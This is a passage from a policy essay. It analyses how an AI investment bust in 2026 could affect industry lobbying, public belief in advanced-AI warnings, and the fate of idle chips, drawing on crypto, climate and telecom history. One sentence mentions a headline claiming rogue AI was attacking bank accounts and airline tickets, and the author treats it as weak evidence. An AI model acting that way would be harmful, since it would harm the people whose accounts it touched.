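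It is unclear whether a bust would make people whose pensions hold AI shares more or less opposed to limits. They would have less left to lose from a limit, but someone who has just lost a fifth of a pension may oppose anything that could prevent a recovery. Their influence looked weak in 2026, when the restrictions passed almost everywhere four weeks after share prices reached record highs on 6 October.

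Access to officials has helped the industry more than votes in Congress have. Branch and Beller report that Republicans, who had received nearly 75% of recent political donations from the technology sector, tried and failed three times in 2025 to stop states regulating AI. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws it considered burdensome.

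The midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, but the president still negotiates treaties, and ratifying one takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An AI company that kept its allies in the White House could still stop an international agreement after losing a great deal of money and the support of most of Congress. Failing companies can also find it easier to meet with officials, as banks did in 2008, if those officials fear that the companies' collapse would hurt everyone else.

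### Why a shrinking industry might lose influence

Trade policy poses a similar problem. Governments often protect declining industries from cheap imports, and economists have long studied how much protection an industry can get as it shrinks.

*Declining Industries and Political-Support Protectionist Motives* (Hillman 2008, first published in 1982) models a government that protects declining industries to gain political support. The usual explanations are that governments do so out of fairness or to provide a kind of insurance against lost income. In the model, a tariff raises the price of a product, which wins support from the industry's owners and loses support among its customers. The government sets the tariff where the two effects balance.

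Ethier (2011), in *The Political-Support View of Protection*, gives a simple version. A small price rise benefits the industry in proportion to its output and costs buyers in proportion to everything they consume, including imports. Suppose the government gives a dollar of industry profit twice the weight of a dollar in buyers' pockets. If people buy 100 units and the domestic industry makes 60 of them, a one-dollar price rise gives the industry a weighted gain of 2 × 60 = 120 and costs buyers 100, so the government introduces a tariff. If imports then reduce the industry's output to 40, the weighted gain is only 80, and the tariff is no longer worth having.

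Hillman's own result is milder than this example. When the world price falls, the government compensates the industry for only part of its loss, according to the summary in Brainard and Verdier's *The Political Economy of Declining Industries* (1993). In a later model by Cassing and Hillman, however, workers and capital leave the industry gradually until the government suddenly ends its protection and the industry collapses.

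If AI companies followed that path, a bust could abruptly create an opportunity to agree on limits. But Brainard and Verdier show that the sudden collapse depends on a special assumption, such as a fixed annual cost of lobbying that does not fall as the industry shrinks. Such a cost might eventually stop a neocloud that cannot pay its bondholders from lobbying, but it seems unlikely to stop Amazon.

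In Brainard and Verdier's model, the decline is smooth, and a larger shock to the industry leads to more protection. Protection also leads to further protection, because a company with a tariff has less need to shrink, so it is still large when the next decision comes and lobbies for more. By the same logic, exemptions that governments granted AI companies early in a bust could preserve the companies' influence for years.

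### Why it might lobby harder

*Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) examines why declining industries often win protection even though growing ones have more money to spend on politics. In the United States and Europe, the most protected industries include farming, textiles, steel and shipbuilding, all of which have declined for decades. Even the protection of American semiconductors went mainly to products in which American firms were losing ground, such as memory chips.

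Their explanation depends on sunk costs, money that a company cannot recover. Suppose that a unit of capacity costs 3 to build. In a boom, companies keep building until a unit is worth 3. If they then persuade the government to grant a favour worth 1 per unit, each unit is worth 4, and newcomers build more until competition pushes the value back down to 3, so the existing companies have paid for the lobbying and gained nothing.

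Now suppose demand collapses and a unit is worth only 1. The same favour raises its value to 2. Nobody will spend 3 to build something worth 2, so no newcomers arrive and the existing owners keep the whole gain. Lobbying has become a good investment because the industry is in trouble, and it remains one until favours raise a unit's value to what it costs to build.

The evidence mostly fits the model. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud cite studies finding that industries with slow or negative growth get more protection, and that average tariffs tend to rise in recessions. Their most relevant evidence comes from work in progress on lobbying expenditure in the United States. A fall in demand had no clear effect on lobbying by itself, but in some versions of the analysis, lobbying rose when the fall hit industries whose capital was hard to recover. The model predicts this rise, but the result is tentative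 because it did not appear in every version.

AI certainly has sunk costs, since hyperscalers and neoclouds have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and buildings that would sell for far less in a bust. But AI companies have also lobbied hard throughout the boom, when the model implies they had little to gain from it. The likely reason is that few newcomers can afford to train the most advanced models, so existing developers keep much of the benefit of favourable rules. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud make the same point about cartels, which have a reason to lobby in good times and bad because they keep competitors out. If that is right, a bust would add desperate neoclouds and their lenders to an industry that already lobbies.

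Each model seems useful for a different kind of limit. In Hillman's model, an industry's influence depends on what it still produces. A bust stops construction, so builders and chipmakers would have less business to defend, and a cap on new data centres would meet weaker resistance. But after a financing bust, the owners of existing chips would have almost as much to defend as before and, by the sunk-cost argument, strong reason to defend it. A bust should therefore weaken opposition least for limits on the use of existing compute, which are also the limits whose cost it reduces least.

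A bust could even lead some companies to support a cap on building data centres. A company with half-empty data centres would benefit from a rule that stopped competitors from adding more. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud warn that industries lobby more for protection when it comes with restrictions on entry or production. Such companies would be awkward allies for people worried about advanced AI, because they would want the cap to raise the price of compute and might oppose any inspection of how they used their own.

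### Crypto after 2022

The cryptocurrency crash is a recent test of how losses affect an industry's political influence. Bitcoin fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to around $16,000 a year later, and the total value of all cryptocurrencies from roughly $3 trillion to about $800 billion. The exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors in that year's elections, giving about $40 million, and later went to prison for fraud.

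At first, events went much as Remmelt would expect. In June 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the two largest crypto exchanges, Binance and Coinbase. That November, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

International bodies acted too. In December 2022 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, agreed to tightly limit how much crypto banks could hold. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, published recommendations for regulating the crypto industry in July 2023. The European Union's crypto law came into force around the same time, although the European Commission had proposed it in 2020, well before the crash.

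So governments can agree on international standards soon after a crash, which is encouraging for supporters of AI limits. But these standards were not binding. Each government had to put them into its own law, and in October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found significant gaps in how countries had done so. The crash also exposed a huge fraud, so prosecutors had laws to enforce and the public had someone to blame. This would not be the case if an AI company had merely borrowed too much.

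The crypto industry recovered its influence quickly. During 2023, while the regulators' lawsuits were under way, the surviving companies set up a super PAC called Fairshake. Its main donors were Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders later funded Leading the Future. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, including around $40 million on the Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost his seat in that race, and Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat.

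In February 2025 the regulator dropped its case against Coinbase. On 18 July, two years and eight months after FTX failed, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The industry had wanted the law because it gave its products a clear legal status.

The crypto industry's experience looks more like Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model than Hillman's. The companies that survived the crash had fewer competitors and faced lawsuits that threatened their business, and they spent far more on politics than the industry had before. A rising bitcoin price helped, but Fairshake began raising money well before bitcoin returned to its old peak.

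Sledge notes that AI companies copied the method with much less success. By 2026 it was working less well for crypto too. A spokesman for Fairshake pointed out that it had supported the winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates. Brown won his Senate race in Ohio, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him returning to the Senate.

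White argues that much of the committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, so public defeats weaken it. Brown had also made data centres a central issue in the campaign. Money may work best on subjects that voters rarely think about, such as stablecoins, but voters now think about data centres. If so, the AI industry would find it harder to make a comeback like crypto's for as long as voters stay interested.

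### Which came first in November 2026

On 5 November, two days after the vote, investors sold technology stocks partly because they expected the results to slow data-centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, who expected at least 10% of planned AI data centres to disappear. Ives also revised his forecast for when growth in the industry's capital spending would peak, from 2028 or 2029 to 2027.

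It is much harder to find the reverse effect, of falling prices on the backlash. According to Stanciuc's figures, the Nasdaq Composite closed on 4 November only about 7% below its record. Most of the measures must have been on the ballot well before October's falls. Showing that losses weaken an industry politically would require examples of politicians or voters who turned against data centres after the crash, and November's elections came too early to provide any.

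The two effects could still reinforce each other. Lower share prices make it harder for neoclouds to raise money, and a company short of money can offer a town less in return for permission to build. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, expects communities to demand higher payments and stricter environmental conditions, which would reduce profits further. Baker, an economist who has argued that AI is a bubble, would welcome the vote if it hastened the bubble's collapse.

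The losses fell mainly on companies that depend on new construction.

| Company | Main role | Change in share price, week of the election |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | neocloud | −16% |
| CoreWeave | neocloud | −15.4% |
| Micron | memory chips | −22% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −8.8% |
| Oracle | cloud | −11.2% |
| Meta | hyperscaler | −0.8% |
| Microsoft | hyperscaler | +1.7% |
| Alphabet | hyperscaler | +2.1% |
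| Amazon | hyperscaler | +7.9% |

(Figures from Baker.)

Baker suggests that voters may have saved the hyperscalers from overspending on data centres that would not pay off. Limits on building also make existing data centres more valuable, which may have helped the hyperscalers because they own many of them. One week of share prices is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the companies with the largest incomes outside AI, and so the most money to spend on politics in a bust, lost the least.

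A deeper bust might also calm the backlash. People objected to companies building data centres near their homes. If the building stopped, some of the anger would probably fade and politicians would face less pressure to do anything more.

### Opposing a data centre and supporting a treaty

Voters who backed restrictions did so mainly for local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger over utility bills and pollution. Building the data centres in another state or country would resolve most of these complaints.

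The day after the election, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States, Oreskovic reports. Local bans could therefore move computing power abroad without reducing the total. That strengthens the argument for an international limit, because companies could avoid national limits by building elsewhere, but it would also give more countries data centres to protect.

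The local rules are also far too loose to substitute for a treaty. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A data centre just under that threshold could run about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 of these chips.

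Some of the opposition goes beyond electricity bills. Sledge describes public anger about AI's threat to jobs as well as data centres, and both leading candidates in the New York primary campaigned on AI safety. Politicians who want an international agreement could try to build on those concerns. But they would have to persuade people who voted to keep a data centre out of their own town to oppose building it anywhere else.

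## Whether a crash makes warnings about advanced AI less believable

An international agreement to stop companies from building superintelligence needs officials in several governments to believe that superintelligence is possible and may come soon. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would make officials doubt this even if AI kept improving. He made the argument after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when policymakers were already asking whether the model was a flop.

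Leicht is probably right that a crash would hurt policies aimed at the most advanced AI more than it would hurt other restrictions. The events of late 2026 give less support to the idea that people stop believing in the technology when share prices fall. But the easiest reactions to find came from investors, journalists and central bankers, not from the politicians who would have to agree to limits.

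### How people who were right could lose credibility

Leicht starts by separating AI progress from AI investment. Investors can't buy shares in AI progress as a whole, only in chips, data centres and particular companies, and some of these bets contradict each other. The United Arab Emirates is building data centres to serve customers worldwide, while other governments want enough capacity at home to avoid depending on other countries. These plans cannot all pay off. Similarly, if the companies that develop AI models capture most of the revenue, those that sell products built on the models will earn less. So some investors will lose heavily even if AI turns out to be as important as they hoped.

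Politics could make the losses larger. AI companies rely on governments for permits, energy, favourable copyright rules and contracts. If officials hear that an "AI winter" has begun, they may be less eager to help, which would give investors another reason to sell. Many AI shareholders already suspect a bubble and would sell quickly.

A crash would then also damage the credibility of people who advise governments on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. They earned their reputations by predicting that AI would progress faster than most people expected. To persuade officials, they emphasised the most impressive test results and the largest investment figures and kept quiet about their doubts. Officials keep notes of such meetings, and after a crash they would compare the notes with the news and trust the advisers less.

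Leicht thinks AI developers have the most credibility to lose in a crash, because they made the most optimistic public predictions. Policies that favour the industry would also suffer, because environmentalists, trade unions and copyright campaigners would cite the losses as proof that the government had fallen for hype. Policies against catastrophic risks would start from a weaker position. Support for them depends on believing that AI will progress very fast, and Leicht thinks they already have no natural supporters on the right or the left, since the right dislikes regulation and the left distrusts predictions from Silicon Valley. After a crash, populist politicians could dismiss every serious claim about AI and campaign for crude restrictions.

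Leicht thinks the danger would remain because the core of AI development would survive. The leading developers would have lower valuations, somewhat less compute and a little more trouble keeping staff. But many of their researchers believe in the work and would stay, and investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres. Leicht also thinks the chips needed for human-level AI may already be on order.

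A small crash could also be useful, as long as serious advocates kept their credibility. Policymakers tend to judge AI by the products they see, so they miss some of the largest risks, such as what companies do internally with unreleased models. Leicht would like to separate AI policy from product news, and a market correction might help.

### How much a crash should change an official's mind

How much a crash should weaken belief in warnings about advanced AI depends on how likely a crash would be even if such AI were coming soon. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive within ten years, and that a crash is 40% likely if it will and 60% likely if it won't. A crash should then lower the official's estimate from 50% to 40%.

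Now suppose advisers have spent years citing investment as proof that powerful AI is on its way. The official may conclude that a crash is only 10% likely if they are right, so the same crash should lower the official's estimate to 14%. A crash would therefore damage the credibility of advisers who relied on investment figures far more than that of advisers who relied on tests of what AI can do.

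Advocates could try to limit the damage by telling officials in advance that a crash is compatible with rapid progress. Leicht thinks it is too late for this, because the public will miss the nuance and sceptics will quote any hedging as further evidence of collapse. Leicht interprets Sam Altman's suggestion that AI was in a bubble as such an attempt, and thinks policymakers saw through it. Leicht instead recommends that people who made aggressive forecasts keep quiet after a crash and return when interest in AI revives.

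That might protect their reputations, but it is a poor plan if they want to use a policy window. If the people who understand compute caps best are keeping quiet while the window is open, officials will adopt someone else's proposals.

### Which limits would lose support

Leicht fears a crash and Remmelt would welcome one, but both expect it to make rules aimed at the most advanced AI harder to pass, even as other restrictions become easier. A crash may change which limits are possible as well as how many.

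Caps on new data centres would probably be the least affected, since most of their supporters worry about electricity bills and pollution. A cap on training compute might survive too, but probably not a strict one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets the threshold for registration at sixteen H100 chips, which, with their cooling, use about as much electricity as twenty American homes. Nobody would insist on inspecting so small a cluster to keep bills down, so the rule makes sense only to someone who fears what a developer could secretly train. A halt to superintelligence development depends even more on that fear.

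The fear of superintelligence is also the best reason for making limits international. A government can protect its own illustrators and electricity customers without asking other countries to do the same, but it cannot protect its citizens from a dangerous system built abroad. A crash could therefore lead to more restrictions on AI and still make a treaty less likely.

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues for the kind of politics that could produce this result in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. He wants policymakers to keep acting on the harms AI companies cause but to reject claims that AI will soon transform the world. He criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for warning in February 2026 that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, and for then meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scherer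 believes that accepting the industry's predictions lets the industry set the terms of the debate.

Scherer's technical case has weakened. It rests partly on a study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, and on the claim that language models understand nothing about the world. By November 2026 models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Politicians could still find the argument persuasive after a crash, particularly if their constituents had lost money. Scherer thinks a crash is likely even if AI merely develops more slowly than investors expect, because many data-centre loans fall due within a few years.

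Sanders is also a counterexample to Leicht's claim that the left rejects the premise of fast AI progress. He takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and supports a moratorium on building data centres. A politician with several reasons to restrict AI could keep supporting a moratorium after a crash and talk less about superintelligence. That would maintain support for a cap on construction, but not the argument for binding other countries to limits.

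### Shares fell while capabilities rose

The autumn of 2026 is a useful test because bad news for AI investors arrived alongside strong evidence that the technology was improving. On 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

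Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR's assessment is the kind of evidence Leicht wanted policymakers to consider, because it concerns what happens inside a company and does not depend on its products or share price. Mowshowitz says the assessment led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner.

On 20 November, the day Nvidia's shares fell 14%, METR published another report. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The best models' horizons had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

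Also on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The proof was very strong evidence that AI had not stopped improving.

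The evidence is more mixed for work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but it is unclear how far the gains carry over to work that nobody can check quickly.

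Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecasts implied horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's data showed and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing. The length of the horizons is open to dispute. A blogger called ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

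An official who read Naam could reasonably conclude that the most dramatic forecasts were wrong. But Naam calls current capabilities impressive, and they still grew, though more slowly than a forecast implied, so this was not a capability bust.

### Whether people blamed the technology or its financing

Most commentators seem to have noticed the difference. Croucher's view that the November fall reflected doubts about financing was fairly typical. On 3 November Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, wrote that investors seemed more worried about how companies were paying for data centres than about demand. Microsoft and Amazon said they could not add capacity fast enough, and Anthropic had paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term compute in the previous quarter. CoreWeave's shares had just fallen 8.6% in a day even though it had $104 billion in signed customer contracts.

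After the worst week, managers who allocate money for large investors told Institutional Investor in *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* that the fundamentals had not changed. One firm, Hirtle & Co., thought expectations had simply been too high. Many of these people owned AI shares, which gave them a reason to defend the technology. The ECB, which had no such stake, also distinguished the technology's prospects from investors' returns. Croucher reports that it warned a boom built on debt could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transformed the world economy.

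Leicht's prediction is about a different audience. Central bankers study financing as part of their job, but a senator may see only that AI companies promised a revolution and then lost a lot of other people's money. The test was also mild, because the hyperscalers had not cut their plans. If they cancelled data centres and laid off researchers for two or three years, a senator would be much harder to persuade that only the financing had failed.

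A crash could also distract people from advanced AI without changing what they believe about it. In *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story* (30 October 2026), the investor Peter Diamandis observed that people had stopped discussing how fast AI was advancing and started discussing whether the industry would collapse. Officials have limited time, and a financial crisis takes up much of it.

Investors' losses evidently did not end readers' interest in the dangers of AI. When Fortune published Minevich's article about the cracking bubble, the top trending story on its website had a headline about the White House "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. One headline is poor evidence of what the White House believed.

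Two polls from before the large falls in share prices give a baseline for public opinion. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, 64% held that view. To find out whether the sell-off changed opinion, pollsters would need to ask a similar sample the same questions again. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of share prices from that of the midterm campaign or the news from mathematics.

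### Concern about climate change after 2008

Researchers have studied a similar question about climate change, where people are also asked to make sacrifices now to avoid a danger that experts predict. American concern fell sharply around the financial crisis. The share who thought global warming was happening dropped from about 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010. Gallup found that 41% worried about it "a great deal" in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource.

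*Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, 2011) found that when an American state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were also less likely to think that global warming was happening and less supportive of policies against it.

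Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Declining public concern about climate change*, using more than thirty years of American polls and evidence from Europe. They argued that economic insecurity explained the timing of the decline better than media coverage, the weather or growing partisanship did, and predicted that concern would recover once the job market improved. Concern recovered, but slowly. Gallup's figure was still 32% in 2015, when unemployment had fallen to about half its peak, and reached 45% in 2017.

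The usual explanation is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they become more anxious about one risk, they pay less attention to others. The Breakthrough Institute's *Partisans, the Weather, or the Economy?* applies this idea from psychology to the recession. People see signs of unemployment every day, while the climate changes gradually.

Later research casts doubt on the link. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz followed the same 1,043 Americans over time and found no association between a decline in local economic conditions and changes in climate beliefs. In a summary titled *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, NCEL, a group of environmentally minded state legislators, emphasises the alternative explanation that people followed the politicians they trusted. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins had earlier combined 74 surveys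 from 2002 to 2010 and also found that cues from political leaders strongly influenced opinion, though economic conditions mattered as well.

Following individuals is a better way to test whether losing income changes someone's beliefs, but it could miss an effect that reached everyone at once. If national news about the recession made people in prosperous and struggling towns equally less worried about the climate, a comparison of local conditions would not detect the change. The Gallup figures also suggest that recessions are not the only cause of low concern, since only 26% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming in 2004, when unemployment was far lower than in 2010.

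During a later downturn, E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* reported that Leiserowitz expected climate attitudes to stay steady while voters' attention moved to the economy. That seems the most plausible reading of the research as a whole. Recessions reliably draw attention away from other issues, but their effect on belief depends heavily on what political leaders say.

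### How far the climate evidence applies to AI

The climate studies are mostly about unemployment, so they apply best to an economy-wide crash. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 but was 4% in November 2026. If a bust mainly hurt AI companies and their investors, most people would keep their jobs and have less reason to stop worrying about other problems.

People also had no reason to treat the 2008 recession as evidence about the climate, since banks had caused it, but an AI crash would look like evidence about AI. The climate studies may therefore measure how a crash distracts people but not the loss of credibility that worries Leicht, which could be the larger effect.

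Blame for a crash could instead increase support for restricting AI. Voters would hold AI companies responsible for an AI bust and might want to punish them. The 2008 crisis gave voters no new reason to restrict fossil fuels because they did not blame oil companies for it. But some executives who promised enormous profits from AI also warned that it could be catastrophic. Angry voters may dismiss the warnings along with the promises, and Scherer already treats both as part of the same sales pitch. Campaigners who have never worked for the industry or taken its money could more credibly say that they had warned about the companies all along.

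If political leaders shape opinion about AI as strongly as they shaped opinion about the climate, a lot depends on who explains the crash first. A president who called it a financial failure, and cited the mathematics of November 2026 as proof that the technology was still advancing, could preserve the case for a treaty. A party that won votes by calling AI a fraud would find it awkward, a year later, to ask other countries for a treaty against superintelligence.

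## What happens to idle chips and data centres

A bust would leave behind the chips and data centres that investors had already paid for. Bankruptcy changes who owns them, but it rarely gives anyone a reason to switch them off. AI developers could therefore keep training large models for several years after new investment stopped, and might pay much less for it than during the boom. Bankruptcy sales also affect whether inspectors could later find the chips.

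### Why capacity outlives its owners

As in the earlier model, a chip is worth running whenever it earns more than its running costs, such as electricity and repairs. Debt does not change this, because the owner owes the loan whether or not the chip runs.

Running costs are small compared with the price of a chip. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip cost about $50,000 when it came out in late 2024. Spread over five years, or 43,800 hours, that is $1.14 an hour. The chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, slightly more than American industry paid on average in 2025, the electricity costs $0.20 an hour.

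Chip rents in autumn 2026 were much higher than either figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the B200's rent at $6.62 an hour in early December. The older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026).

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate price when new | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Price per hour over five years | $0.68 | $1.14 |
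| Power, including cooling | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Electricity per hour at 10 cents | $0.14 | $0.20 |
| Rent per hour, autumn 2026 | $2.74 | $6.62 |

Besides electricity, the owner pays for staff, repairs and network connections. Even if these extra expenses tripled the B200's running cost to $0.60 an hour, the rent would have to fall by 91% before the owner saved money by switching the chip off.

Suppose a bust pushes the rent down to $1 an hour. The chip then earns $0.40 an hour more than it costs to run, which is not enough to repay $50,000 plus interest, so the owner defaults and the lender takes the chip. The lender gets nothing if the chip stays off, so it will either run the chip or sell it. A buyer who expects to use the chip for three more years would earn about $10,500 after running costs and might pay a little less for it. At that price, the new owner can make a profit even if the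 rent stays at $1 an hour.

DSHR's Blog reaches a similar discount in a different way. If a borrower defaults after a year, a lender that assumed a five-year life would value the chip at 80% of its purchase price. A buyer who knows that a much better chip will be available within a year might offer 20%.

Better chips also eventually make old ones worthless. Each generation does more calculations with the same electricity, so the price of a calculation falls until an old chip earns less than its power costs. By one estimate, bitcoin-mining machines have reached this point after 15 months. Where electricity is scarce, owners may replace a chip while it still covers its power costs, because a newer one could earn more from the same grid connection. A bust would reduce competition for grid connections, so some old chips would stay in use longer.

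### The fibre overbuild of 1996 to 2002

The telecom industry went through all of this on a huge scale. In 1996 Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition, just as the web was making the internet popular. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute the boom that began in 1997 to both changes. Nobody could reliably predict demand in such a new market, and the forecasts were very inaccurate.

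The worst forecast was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than tenfold a year. This had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996. In April 1998, a US Department of Commerce paper repeated the claim as an estimate by UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom (Odlyzko, 2010, *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*). By then traffic was only doubling each year. Over four years, annual doubling multiplies traffic by 16, while tenfold annual growth multiplies it by 10,000. A company that planned for tenfold growth would therefore have expected 625 times as much traffic as annual doubling produces.

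Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, had pointed out the error during the boom. In his slides, *Internet growth myths*, he concluded that there was already a fibre glut, which would take a long time to absorb.

Companies laid the cable anyway. A consultant told Gerena, who wrote about the region's telecom companies for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company in Washington put its fibre next to what a competitor had buried the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching because the digging was disrupting traffic and business. Like the data-centre votes of 2026, the moratorium was a local limit on building that had little to do with whether the technology was a good investment.

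Odlyzko told The Economist that the telecom industry had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). Noam (2006), an economist at Columbia University, wrote that telecom companies worldwide accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt.

In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of the fibre in the United States was in use. This figure overstates the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than the fibre itself, so it was sensible to lay spare strands. But even the fibre in use could have carried far more traffic, because engineers had learned to send more than a hundred signals down one strand using different colours of light.

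The monthly price of capacity fell from $675 per megabit per second in 2000 to $90 in 2004 and $12 in 2008, according to William Norton, a consultant who tracked what American networks paid for internet connections. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. By Noam's account, telecom shares lost $4 trillion of value, capital investment fell by half and the industry did not stabilise until 2004.

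Buyers got the networks for a small fraction of what they had cost. Singapore's state-owned ST Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had reported $22 billion of assets when it failed. The Indian company VSNL paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost Tyco about $3 billion. Another Indian company, Reliance, bought the cable operator FLAG Telecom for $207 million. Caslon, an Australian research firm, reports that investors paid $25 million for the satellite company Iridium, which had spent around $6 billion.

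The new owners did not have to repay the money borrowed to build the networks, so they could charge less than competitors that still had their old debts. This probably pushed some of those competitors into bankruptcy too. The capacity stayed on the market despite the losses, and prices stayed low until demand grew.

### How American regulators responded

Regulators mainly tried to keep the networks running. American law requires telecom carriers, even bankrupt ones, to get permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they stop serving customers. When WorldCom failed, FCC chairman Michael Powell told Congress that the first priority was to protect customers from losing service. He also wanted to root out fraud and was open to mergers that would help the industry recover.

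In 2003 the FCC freed telephone companies from much of their duty to let competitors use new fibre connections to homes, hoping to encourage investment. Two years later it approved Verizon's purchase of MCI, formerly WorldCom, and the telephone company SBC's purchase of AT&T.

The FCC therefore did nothing to take excess capacity out of use and tried to restart investment in parts of the industry. AI regulators would probably feel similar pressure after a bust. Hospitals and software companies that relied on a failed developer's models would want the government to keep those models available, which would require chips.

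Customers did not always keep their service, however. When the broadband provider NorthPoint failed in 2001, AT&T bought its equipment for $135 million but did not take on its customers, and about 100,000 connections stopped working. A data centre could similarly keep running after a bust even if the AI developer that had rented it went out of business.

### How a glut could help AI developers

A glut of compute would hurt the companies that own chips much more than the developers that rent them. Suppose compute makes up 60% of a developer's costs. If rents halve, its total costs fall by 30%, so it could lose a lot of revenue without being worse off. It could also quickly cut spending on training and rely on income from its existing products until investors returned. A data-centre owner, by contrast, needs years of rent to recover what it has already spent.

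Cheap compute could also change what researchers work on. With less pressure from managers to release products, they might try new kinds of model, some of which might need less compute. Such models would weaken a compute cap agreed during the bust, because developers could do more within it.

Many developers would not benefit from cheaper chips immediately, though. SemiAnalysis found that big AI developers and hyperscalers had taken nearly all the new chips in 2026 under contracts of up to five years, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). A developer with such a contract has to keep paying the boom price unless it renegotiates or defaults. Some developers also depend on hyperscalers for investment. If a hyperscaler lost interest in AI, its partners might have less money for research even as chips became cheaper.

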